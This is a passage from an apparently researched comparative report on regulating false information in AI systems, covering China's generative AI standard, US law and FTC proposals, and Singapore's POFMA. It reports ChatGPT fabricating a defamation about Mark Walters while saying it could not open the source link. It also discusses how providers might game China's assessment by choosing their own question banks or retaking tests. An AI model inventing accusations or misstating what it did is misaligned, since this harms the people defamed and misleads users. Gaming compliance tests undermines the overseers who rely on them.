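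The standard lists false information in the first group, as one of eight ways to violate socialist core values. It thus treats false information as a political and social harm, and it gives assessors no method for establishing that something is false. Article 19 of the Covenant does not allow restrictions to protect the national image, though China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

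### Accuracy as a separate requirement

The standard covers accuracy separately, in its requirements for model output. Providers must use technical measures to make answers "conform to common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception" and to reduce errors. Scientific knowledge and mainstream perception conflict on many home remedies, and the standard does not rank them. Political and historical questions may have no scientific consensus, which leaves only mainstream perception, and the Chinese state has a large influence on what the public hears.

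The accuracy requirement has no pass mark. An assessor reads the provider's technical plans and checks that they include measures to improve accuracy. For the 31 risks, by contrast, an assessor asks the model at least 1,000 questions and counts the bad answers. Inaccuracy counts directly only in the last group of risks, which concerns sensitive services such as medical advice. A provider with a bank of 2,000 questions may devote as few as 20 to that group.

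The rules for labelled training examples show the same priority. If a spot check finds inaccurate content in a batch, workers relabel it. If it finds illegal content, or lawful but undesirable content ("unhealthy" in the standard), the provider must discard the whole batch.

A model could therefore pass while getting many facts wrong. Saying that the Qing dynasty fell in 1921 instead of 1912 involves none of the 31 risks, while accurately describing how soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989 may involve two or three, including those concerning social stability and the national image. Training the model to give a vague or misleading account of the killings instead would raise its score.

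Developers in every country normally test accuracy and harmfulness separately, because accurate information, such as a recipe for nerve gas, can still be harmful. The Chinese standard is unusual in counting political offence as a harm, and in measuring harm numerically while checking accuracy only on paper. The 90% score that a Chinese service needs is therefore no evidence of how truthful the service is.

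### The pass marks, from training data to answers

The standard sets limits at each stage of building a model.

| Stage | Minimum check | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | A random sample of each source | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| Filtered data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered data, checked by software | 10% of all data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
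| Model's answers | 1,000 questions checked by people, and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

A source can be a website, a data supplier or a published dataset. The provider samples it before and after collecting data, and the 5% limit applies to the whole source both times. If 60 of 1,000 sampled articles on a foreign newspaper's site discuss Tibetan independence in forbidden terms, the provider can't use any of the site. Providers may use foreign data, including data from Taiwan and Hong Kong, if they combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. The 2024 predecessor also barred any information that Chinese authorities had blocked. The new text drops this rule, though the 5% limit probably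 excludes many of the same sites.

Providers must then filter all remaining data using keywords, classifying software or human checks. In a manual sample of 4,000 items, no more than 160 are allowed to contain forbidden material. The pass mark is higher for software checks, probably because providers tend to check the data with the same kind of tool that cleaned it, which has already removed what it can detect.

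The keyword list must contain at least 10,000 entries, with at least 200 for each risk in the core-values group and 100 for each kind of discrimination, and the provider should update it weekly. The category minimums add up to only 2,500, so the provider chooses the subjects of most of the list. Providers use the keywords to clean data and to help screen what users type, and they must suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden content. Even a model that runs on a phone needs a module that checks its output with tools such as a keyword list, keeps logs, and downloads new keywords when the phone is online.

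The provider also writes the bank of questions used to test the finished model. The bank must contain at least 2,000 questions and be updated monthly. It needs at least 50 questions on each core-values risk, so false and harmful information, which is one of those risks, may make up just 2.5% of the bank. At that share, a random draw of 1,000 questions would include about 25 on false and harmful information. A model that failed all 25 but did well on the rest would pass comfortably.

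Under the standard's definitions, the 90% mark applies to content that comes directly from the model, before any further processing. A provider therefore has to change the model itself and can't pass by adding a strict filter to an uncensored one. The standard suggests fine-tuning the model on labelled safety examples and using a bank of risky questions to keep improving and retesting it. When a company publishes the model for download, these restrictions can reach users in other countries.

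### How much luck is in the refusal test

A model must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions from the must-refuse bank. Whether it does so depends partly on which questions the assessor happens to draw. If the model refuses each question with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of passing is the binomial sum

P(pass) = Σ C(300, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 285 to 300,

where C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions the model refuses.

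A model with a true refusal rate of 93% is below the 95% limit, but it still passes the test 10.3% of the time. A model at exactly 95% passes 56.8% of the time, and one at 97% passes 98.0% of the time. The same three probabilities apply to the must-answer test for models that wrongly refuse 7%, 5% or 3% of legitimate questions. A model exactly at both limits has only about a 32% chance of passing both tests, while one that beats each limit by two percentage points has a 96% chance.

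Developers thus have a reason to aim well above the official marks. They may also be tempted to retake a failed test, since the 93% model would pass at least once in five fresh draws about 42% of the time. Luck matters less in the test of answers, which uses a larger sample. A model whose true rate is two points below the 90% mark passes that test only about 3% of the time. The formula somewhat overstates the role of chance when the question bank is small, because a draw of 300 from 500 fixed questions covers most of them.

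### Why silence is not a safe answer

The must-answer bank exists because a developer could otherwise pass the must-refuse test by having the model decline anything political. According to the standard, a model should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out forbidden content, and "all other questions shall be answered". The bank must cover China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 questions on each.

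A user might ask a model how Huang Jiguang died. Huang was a Chinese soldier in the Korean War who, according to the official account, blocked a machine-gun slit with his body in 1952. Declining to answer would be a wrongful refusal under the standard. If the model says the story may be embellished, a reviewer could mark the answer as defaming Huang's honour or as content prohibited by the law on heroes and martyrs. Retelling the official account satisfies both tests. Together, the tests favour a model that has learned the approved answer over one that has learned to avoid the subject. This also makes the influence of the rules harder for a user to notice than a refusal would.

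The provider decides which questions belong in which bank. It can put questions about the Tang dynasty in the must-answer bank and questions about 1989 in the must-refuse bank, and the model can then answer the former while refusing the latter. The provider of a specialised model may leave subjects that the model does not deal with out of the must-answer bank, but must then add them to the must-refuse bank, so a cooking assistant would have to decline questions about martyrs. The standard does not define refusal, so a reply that changes the subject, or offers two sentences of praise for China's development, might count as an answer.

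### A recommended standard with a compulsory filing

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, and PAI Platform's *China GB/T45654-2025 (Generative AI Security Standard)* lists it as guidance. Only the 5% limit on sources and the 90% mark for answers appear among the main requirements. An appendix "for reference" contains the keyword and question banks, the 96% and 98% marks and the refusal rates. The standard's 2024 predecessor, in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), had the same figures in the main text.

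In practice a provider can't ignore the standard, because it supports a compulsory procedure. Article 17 of the 2023 measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The April 2023 draft would have required an assessment from every provider before launch, as the Library of Congress (2023) noted. The final wording is narrower but still vague, and it very likely covers a general chatbot that discusses the news. According to its introduction, the standard is mainly meant for the services described in Article 17, and filing is one of its uses.

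Under the 2024 document, the provider assessed itself or hired an outside agency, recorded in a report whether the service met each requirement, and submitted the report with its filing. A company that built its service on someone else's model had to choose one already on file, which excluded foreign models whose developers had never filed. By 1 November 2025, the CAC had 611 generative AI services on file, according to GMT8 Press' *73 new generative AI services have been filed* (2025). Local offices had registered another 306 applications through a simpler process for those that call a filed model directly.

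After launch, users may report a service that breaks the rules, and officials may demand an explanation of its training data and labelling. Officials can suspend the service if a violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it. A company that depends on staying online therefore has good reason to treat a recommended pass mark as a minimum.

Still, CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The standard calls for a new safety assessment after every important update, which could mean several a year, each with thousands of answers for people to read. Much also depends on the provider's good faith, because the provider writes the questions, sets the criteria for a bad answer and keeps the records from which an assessor draws a sample. A model with few restrictions would score well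 on easy questions, while a cautious company could write hard ones and end up restricting its model far more than the rules require. Providers must publish their service's limitations and a summary of the models behind it, but not their questions or scores, so outsiders have to test a model to learn how strict it is.

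## The United States: protected falsehoods and federal demands for accurate output

The United States does not require a chatbot's answers to pass a test before launch, and no general law lists the falsehoods a model must avoid. The First Amendment protects most false speech and most of a publisher's decisions about what to print. Since 2025, federal officials have nevertheless pressed developers for accurate and "unbiased" output, using the government's spending on AI and the law against misleading consumers.

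### False speech and its exceptions

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, an elected member of a California water board, told a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor. He had never served in the military. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, a 2005 law that made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck the law down 6 to 3.

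The government had argued that false statements have no value and so deserve no protection. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of the six, disagreed. The law punishes some lies, but in those cases the lie also causes some further harm, such as cheating a buyer or corrupting a trial. Kennedy warned that accepting the government's argument would let it draw up a list of subjects on which false statements are crimes. Many of the statutes Chesterman counted are lists of that kind. Kennedy also thought that officials could have answered Alvarez with an online database of medal winners.

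The other two justices in the majority applied a less demanding test and thought a narrower law might survive. In 2013, Congress passed one that applies only to people who lie about medals to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit. No opinion won five votes, so it remains unclear how strong a reason the government needs to punish a deliberate lie.

The established exceptions include defamation, fraud, perjury and lying to federal officials. Misleading advertising is another, because courts give commercial speech (speech that proposes a transaction) less protection than other speech, and none if it misleads. Almost all the exceptions require identifiable harm, and most require a guilty state of mind.

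The resident who wrongly warned neighbours about the tap water has therefore done nothing illegal. A neighbour who made up the story for attention would probably not be breaking the law either, but one who made it up to sell water filters would be committing fraud. A company can still be stricter than the law, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. If OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to repeat the rumour, it does not violate users' constitutional rights.

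### Election deepfakes

More than half the states have passed laws on deceptive AI-generated media in elections, and federal courts have been hard on the broader ones. California passed two in 2024, after Christopher Kohls posted a parody advert that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice to make her appear to call herself a diversity hire. One law allowed lawsuits against people who spread deceptive media about candidates close to an election, and required labels on parodies. The other required large platforms to remove or label such material.

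Kohls sued, and in October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the law on individuals, noting that the required label would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video. In August 2025 Mendez struck down both laws, ruling that the one on individuals violated the First Amendment and that the one on platforms conflicted with Section 230, the 1996 provision that limits platforms' liability. In 2026 a federal court in Hawaii ruled against that state's law in a case brought by the satirical site The Babylon Bee. *AI Policy Statement; Matter No. P264200* (2026), by the civil liberties group ACLU, cites both cases as authority that the First Amendment protects AI-generated political speech.

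These are trial court decisions, which do not bind judges elsewhere. Minnesota's law, which carries criminal penalties, survived an early challenge in 2025, but only on procedural grounds. An appeals court found that one challenger had waited too long to sue and that the law did not cover Kohls's labelled parodies.

A law against lies about when or where to vote would be more likely to survive in court. The Supreme Court remarked in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. But a law limited to intentional deception would not cover a chatbot's mistake about a polling date. So when a model refuses to imitate a candidate's voice, it is usually following its developer's policy, not a state law.

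### Defamation by a model

Defamation law can apply when a model makes a mistake about a particular person. The claimant must show that a false statement of fact damages their reputation, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement was communicated to at least one other person, who can be the user of a private chat. Public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the risk. Private individuals usually need to prove only negligence. When a model composed the statement, the court has to examine what people at the company knew and how careful they were. Section 230 may not protect the company, because it covers information that someone else provided, which probably excludes a sentence composed by the company's own model.

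*Walters v. OpenAI* was the first of these cases to reach a judgment on such questions. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun news site, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT responded that it could not open the link, then produced a summary anyway, in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl soon found that the accusation was false and never published it.

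In May 2025, Georgia state judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, given OpenAI's general warnings about errors and ChatGPT's own statement about the link. She also found that Walters had not shown negligence, because OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them, and releasing a model known to make mistakes was not negligent in itself. Walters, a public figure, had not shown actual malice either, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

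The decision gives developers a good reason to display warnings, but it does not make a warning a complete defence. Riehl was a journalist who had the real complaint and did not believe the answer he received. The developer would have a much harder case to defend if an employer had rejected a job applicant because of a similar answer. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor, alleges similar harm in a 2025 lawsuit against Google. It says customers cancelled contracts after an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the contractor.

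Robby Starbuck's suit against Meta raised a different point about fault. Starbuck said the company's chatbot continued to falsely place him at the Capitol riot for months after he notified Meta in August 2024. A company that has received such a notice can't easily claim ignorance. The parties settled in August 2025, before a court decided that argument. As part of the settlement, Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its models, which a court probably could not have ordered as a remedy for a false statement.

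In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google in Delaware for at least $15 million over invented accusations, including sexual assault. Google moved to dismiss the case the following month, arguing that Starbuck had not identified anyone who was misled and that false output is a known problem of language models, which it discloses to users. This resembles the reasoning in *Walters*, though Starbuck's warnings to the company make the question of fault harder for Google than it was for OpenAI.

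The threat of such suits can change what a model says even without a court judgment. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted in a bribery case that he had in fact exposed. The cause appeared to be a filter on the name itself, which blocked true statements about him as well as the false one.

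### The government as a customer

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It governs which language models federal agencies may buy, and it names some ideas the administration objects to, including critical race theory and systemic racism. The government has more freedom when it buys models than when it regulates them. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, three digital-rights groups, oppose federal regulation of AI output, but they accept in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that the order may well be lawful for models the government itself procures.

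The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles". The White House budget director's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), explains how to apply them. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

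An official might ask a model whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment and get an answer that cites only the studies that found no effect. The answer would comply if the official had asked for the case in favour of a rise, and it might comply if the instruction to favour those studies was in a system prompt the official could read. It would break the neutrality principle if the developer had trained the model to favour them without disclosing it. If the model had picked up the preference from its training text, the bias would not be intentional, but the answer might still fail the truth-seeking principle by omitting contrary evidence.

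Unlike the Chinese standard, the memorandum sets no pass mark and requires no bank of questions. Agencies judge compliance mainly from documents. Every vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data (often called a model card or system card), guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency that wants more can ask about training that affects factual accuracy, system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with any other government's rules, which would include changes made to reduce a risk under the EU's Digital Services Act or to comply with a US state's rules. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable.

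Agencies are to make the disclosure requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. A single bad answer is not enough to end a contract. The memorandum applies to new contracts and, where practicable, to existing ones, but it is not binding for national security systems. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

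The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, drafted a tougher contract clause in February 2026. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), differs from the memorandum on several points.

| Subject | Memorandum M-26-04 | GSA draft clause |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological judgments built in on purpose | Forbidden unless the user asks for them or can readily see them | Forbidden, with no exception |
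| Refusals | Agencies may ask what the filters block | The system may not refuse a task because of the vendor's discretionary policies |
| Changes made to comply with other rules | Agencies may ask about them | The contractor must disclose whether there are any within 30 days of the award |
| Testing | Agencies may ask for the vendor's own results | The government may run its own tests and keep the methods secret |
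| Breach | Termination for default if the vendor refuses to correct it | Suspension of use, or termination for cause with the vendor liable for decommissioning costs |

The missing exception matters most for disclosure, because the memorandum lets a vendor keep a contested judgment in its model if users can see it, and the GSA draft does not. The draft does, however, require only "commercial efforts" to comply. It also lists "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of a dogma and gives no example from the political right.

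The ban on refusals does not require any change to a model's weights. A vendor would apparently have to disable a filter or system prompt instruction that blocks a lawful government task, but it could keep a refusal that the model learned in post-training. The draft would also bar foreign AI systems, including those trained to meet the Chinese standard.

These terms cover only what the government buys. A vendor could sell agencies a separate version, but if it retrains the model everyone uses, the contract will also affect the answers the public gets.

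### Undisclosed steering as deception

A second order, Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, could affect every commercial chatbot. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, to explain how the ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI and when it overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". In response, the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July. The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish it, according to the agency's announcement (FTC, 2026). Comments closed on 31 July. At the end of August the Federal Register still carried only the proposal, and no final version appears to have followed.

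The argument begins with advertising. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive practices, and the FTC has long treated a statement, act or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer on a point that matters to their choices. In the FTC's view, AI companies have told the public, directly and by implication, that their systems aim to give the best answer that technology and resources allow. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of the marketing the agency relies on, such as Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The agency also says that over 90% of users do not check the answers they get.

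The FTC argues that a company deceives its users if it trains a system to pursue an aim other than accuracy without telling them. Its example is a developer that secretly trains a model to correct "historical injustices" when it answers factual questions. The motive is irrelevant, so a company that distorts answers to obey a state law is as liable as one that does it for profit. A state law that requires a company to deceive people conflicts with Section 5, which prevails because it is federal law.

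The FTC's theory of deception does not cover ordinary errors, such as a chatbot wrongly reporting that tap water is contaminated. The FTC could object, however, if the developer had quietly trained the chatbot to play down contamination reports. The EU's rules focus on a service's effects and China's on the content of its answers, but the FTC's theory focuses on the developer's aims and on whether users know about them.

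A company can therefore keep its aims if it discloses them well enough. The law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis, *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), explains that a notice in the terms of service would probably not be enough, nor would a single notice that later marketing obscured. The more an aim would surprise users, the more prominent the notice has to be. The firm could not tell whether a general statement that outputs comply with anti-discrimination law would be enough.

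Complying with foreign law may raise the same problem. In August 2025 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned more than a dozen technology companies that they might violate Section 5 if they censored Americans to satisfy European or British rules. A developer that changed its model worldwide to reduce an election risk in the EU without telling American users could face a similar accusation.

### The Colorado dispute

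The state law that the FTC singles out, Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, not with misinformation. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in federal court on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the act forced developers to discriminate. On 27 April the court temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing it. According to PPC Land, the order also covers legislation that amends the act.

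In May the legislature replaced the act with Senate Bill 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new version focuses on disclosure and consumer rights in automated decisions, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC acknowledged that the state had "materially revised" the law but said it still had many of the same concerns. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* identifies the provision at issue, which the FTC reads as meaning that developers could be liable for discriminatory outcomes their customers cause.

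A developer might find that its software for ranking job applicants ranks women lower, and adjust it. The FTC worries that the developer would be replacing accurate rankings with politically acceptable ones while still advertising accuracy. The ACLU replies that the original rankings may have been the inaccurate ones, citing a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center also rejects the idea that any correction for bias makes a system less accurate.

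The FTC's fear is justified only if the adjustment makes the rankings worse at predicting who will do the job well, and someone would have to test that in each case. The Colorado law has little to do with how a chatbot answers a question about vaccines or an election, but the deception theory does apply to such answers, and most of the criticism concerns them.

### Does the FTC become the judge of truth?

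The FTC rejected a similar request in 2004, when campaigners asked it to investigate Fox News for calling itself "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, then its chairman, reasoned that nobody could assess the slogan without assessing the news. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) cite the episode in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a filing by a technology policy think tank, to argue that the FTC cannot police claims of objectivity without policing objectivity itself. They add that encyclopaedias made much grander promises of impartiality for a century, and that the agency challenged their sales methods but not their articles.

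Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF also argue that a model needs post-training, which consists of choices about which answers are better, so there is no neutral version against which an official could measure distortion. They warn that a later commission could use the same power against a model's treatment of climate science or vaccine safety.

Defenders of the proposal can reply that the FTC would compare a company's promises with its chatbot's design, not rule on the truth of each answer. If a company advertised a chatbot as politically neutral but instructed raters to favour one party during training, the FTC could prove the contradiction from documents. *Rodale Press* (1967) is a precedent, since the FTC challenged the advertising for a health encyclopaedia without ruling on the book's contents.

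*Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) supports a narrower version of this theory. Sayyed, a former FTC official, thinks users deserve to know when a system pursues aims they would not expect, and agrees that hallucinations should be exempt. But Sayyed would limit the theory to checkable facts, such as whether a system consulted the sources it named or followed a stated constraint. Advice about a marriage or a judgment on a disputed historical question has no single "best output" to compare it with.

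With that limit, the reply is convincing, but the FTC's proposal goes further. It relies on an implied promise that the agency infers from several companies' slogans. The 90% figure shows that people rely on chatbots, but it doesn't show what they expect of the training. As Sayyed notes, the evidence that any company secretly distorts facts is a single news report about an Anthropic employee's remarks.

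The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, is more supportive. Its *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) calls the proposal an important step and asks the agency to also require chatbots to tell users when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by governments such as Russia's or China's. The agency could check a source's origin without judging its accuracy, but it would still have to decide which governments count as adversaries.

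### Is a model's output protected speech?

Much of the opposition rests on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. The Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts as expression, and said the government should not try to "un-bias" it. The ACLU argues that a developer makes the same kind of choice when it writes rules about extremist content or reliable sources. The First Amendment also protects users' right to receive information. Opposition comes from outside the left as well. *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation, a law group that promotes free enterprise, also describes the proposal as a First Amendment violation.

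*Moody* did not settle how the First Amendment applies to AI. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a choice is still expressive if a company leaves it to a language model. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, that a chatbot's output is speech. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC would likely answer a First Amendment challenge by arguing that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect, and not editorial judgment.

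Whether that answer works depends on whether the advert or the chatbot's answer is misleading. An advert for a chatbot is commercial speech, but Szóka and colleagues argue that the chatbot's answer to a question about history is not. They accept that a hidden payment behind a product recommendation would be deceptive. On political subjects, the agency would have to rely on the advert alone, and a slogan such as "Meet your thinking partner" commits the company to very little.

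The FTC's choice of examples further weakens its position. The harms in its statement are "equity", the correction of historical injustices and "left-wing ideology". It exempts refusals to produce legally unprotected content and limits imposed for cybersecurity. As Sayyed points out, a user who meets an undisclosed safety refusal also doesn't get what they asked for. A neutral rule would therefore require evidence of what users expect in both cases. Without it, a court may conclude that the agency is punishing a viewpoint.

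Mandatory disclosure also raises a constitutional question. The government may generally require businesses to state "purely factual and uncontroversial information", but it has a weak case for making a company describe its own values as an ideology that overrides accuracy. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest requiring developers to publish their system prompts instead. These prompts already exist, and publishing them would not force a company to accept the government's description of them. But it would not reveal preferences the model learned in post-training, which users are least able to detect.

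### Can the FTC override state law?

The claim about state law is the weakest part of the proposal. A policy statement describes how an agency intends to enforce a law. It creates no new duties, and a court would decide for itself whether Section 5 displaces Colorado's act. Sayyed adds that the two laws do not conflict under the FTC's own argument, because if adequate disclosure prevents deception, a developer can comply with both by adjusting its software to satisfy Colorado and telling users that it has done so.

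A federal law can override a state law that obstructs the federal law's purpose, even if a company could obey both. Arnold & Porter think the FTC might argue on this basis that Colorado's act pushes developers towards changes that are hard to explain fully to users, and so makes hidden distortion more likely. The FTC would need evidence of what developers do under the act, which does not take effect until 2027.

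Some groups agree with the FTC about state AI laws but not about the remedy. The Cato Institute credits the agency with drawing attention to the free speech problems in those laws, but urges restraint in using Section 5. *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), from the free-market R Street Institute, counts more than 1,800 pending AI bills, most of them in the states, and warns that companies can't build fifty versions of the same chatbot. It calls on Congress to set a national framework and opposes giving a federal agency the job of deciding which outputs ideology has distorted.

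## Other countries: correction orders, criminal offences and election rules

Since 2019, any minister in Singapore has been able to decide that an online statement is false and order whoever published it to add a correction. The United Kingdom, Turkey and Russia rely more on criminal offences. Brazil, South Korea and India give much of the responsibility to platforms, publishers and election campaigns. Australia tried something similar but gave up.

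### Singapore: correction by order

Singapore's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2019), usually called POFMA, applies only to statements of fact, which it defines as statements that a reasonable person would consider "a representation of fact". The act treats a statement as false if any part of it is "false or misleading", taken alone or in context, so a sentence that is accurate word for word can still count as false.

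Singapore's Ministry of Law takes a surprisingly permissive approach to opinions in its guidance, *How the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act Applies*. Someone who writes that climate change does not exist is giving an opinion, and so is a medical researcher who advises against a vaccine because certain studies suggest it may cause autism. But if the first writer cites a study that does not exist, or the researcher misquotes the studies' percentages, that part is a false statement of fact. Chatbots sometimes invent references, so their answers could contain false statements of fact even when the views they express count as opinions.

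The minister must also be "of the opinion" that acting is in the public interest. The act's list of public interests includes security, public health, public finances, elections and relations with other countries. It also includes preventing "a diminution of public confidence" in the government, which is hard to reconcile with the aims allowed by Article 19 of the Covenant, a treaty Singapore has not joined.

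The usual order is a Correction Direction, which requires the publisher to add a notice but lets the original statement stay up. POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) lists 146 of these in 92 cases, plus 39 orders requiring a platform to carry the notice. By 1 July 2026, ministers had never used their powers to order an author to stop communicating a statement or a platform to disable access to it, but internet providers had received five orders to block sites.

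Under the fuller text on Singapore Statutes Online, a minister can issue a Correction Direction to someone who had no reason to think the statement was false. The criminal offence is narrower because it requires "knowing or having reason to believe" that the statement is false and likely to harm one of the listed interests. The maximum penalty for an individual is five years in prison and a fine of S$50,000. The resident who innocently spread the tap-water rumour might have to post a correction but would not be a criminal. The Ministry of Law's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act* states that there is "no criminal punishment for sharing falsehoods in good faith". Chesterman's maximum severity score for Singapore is easy to misread without this distinction.

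But ignoring an order is a crime, even for someone who believed the original statement. An individual can get up to 12 months in prison and a S$20,000 fine. CNA's *Activist Kokila Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order* (2026) reported on the first such trial in October. Annamalai had responded to the order with an article explaining why she was not complying.

### Who has to prove the truth in Singapore

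A person who receives an order must first ask the minister to cancel it and can then appeal to the High Court. The court can set the order aside on only three grounds: the person did not communicate the statement, the statement is true or is not a statement of fact, or compliance is technically impossible. The court cannot set the order aside on the ground that it was not in the public interest. The order normally stays in force during the appeal.

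Singapore's High Court judges disagreed about who had to prove whether a statement was false. The Court of Appeal, the country's highest court, considered the question in *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v AG* (2021). According to Malay Mail (2021), it upheld the act as constitutional and put the burden of proof on the person who made the statement.

I-CONnect's *Giving Substance to Singapore's Fake News Law* points out that the courts still make the final decision on whether a statement is true. One of the two appellants, the opposition Singapore Democratic Party, won in part. The minister had accused the party of claiming that employment had fallen among citizens and permanent residents. The party had written only about citizens, so it had not made the statement the minister wanted corrected.

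Such victories are rare. MDDI and MinLaw's *MDDI-MinLaw Joint Statement on Print Correction Notices under POFMA* (2026) counts 24 Correction Directions in six years against The Online Citizen, a news site often critical of the government. The site challenged three in court and lost each time. The site may usually have been wrong, but any outsider would find some of the disputed statements very hard to prove.

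MDDI's *The Online Citizen's (TOC) Alternate Website and Heidoh's Website* (2026), a notice from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, lists examples of claims that led to orders in March 2026. One was that the government had chosen not to act against two Singaporeans who allegedly served in the Israeli army because it wanted to preserve relations with Israel. The publisher has to prove the government's reasons, even though the government is the one that knows them. After these orders, the ministry restricted the two sites that carried the claim for two years. The sites must carry a warning that they have communicated multiple falsehoods, and their operator may not profit from them.

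The government has applied the act to AI cautiously. In June 2024, officials said it could deal with AI-generated misinformation "under some conditions", according to The Straits Times' *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed*, but they did not name the conditions. In March 2026, MDDI (2026) told Parliament why no minister had issued corrections for AI-generated YouTube videos with invented stories about Singapore's politics, including the prime minister's resignation. It said that residents could tell the stories were made up, and that YouTube had already removed most of the videos under its own rules.

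In May, MDDI confirmed that Correction Directions can cover falsehoods in deepfake videos. A day later, in answer to a question about language models, it said that the misinformation laws "extend to harms that could result from the use of AI and its output". The ministry is still studying whether there are gaps in accountability, and it gave no example of an order against a chatbot's developer.

### Criminal offences in the United Kingdom, Turkey and Russia

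Section 179 of the United Kingdom's *Online Safety Act 2023* is among the narrowest of these offences. It applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to anyone who sends a message containing information "that the person knows to be false". The sender must also intend "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to someone likely to see it and have no reasonable excuse. Having reason to believe the message is false is not enough, nor is causing harm unintentionally. The maximum prison sentence is six months, which will rise to 51 weeks if a pending change to sentencing law takes effect.

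Recognised news publishers are exempt from the offence, so a newspaper could print a story that it would be a crime for a reader to make up and post.

During the riots of August 2024, a man in Derby, Dimitrie Stoica, streamed himself on TikTok pretending to flee from a far-right mob. He pleaded guilty under section 179 and received three months in prison. Such cases are fairly uncommon. According to prosecution service figures reported by The Telegraph and cited by the Free Speech Union, a campaign group, 292 people were charged with communications offences under the act, only 23 of them for false communications. Most of the others were accused of sending threats.

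Turkey added Article 217/A to its penal code in October 2022. It punishes anyone who publicly spreads untrue information about national security, public order or public health "solely with the motive of creating anxiety, fear or panic among the public", in a way liable to disturb public peace. The sentence is one to three years in prison, increased by half if the person hid their identity. The Constitutional Court refused to strike down the article in November 2023.

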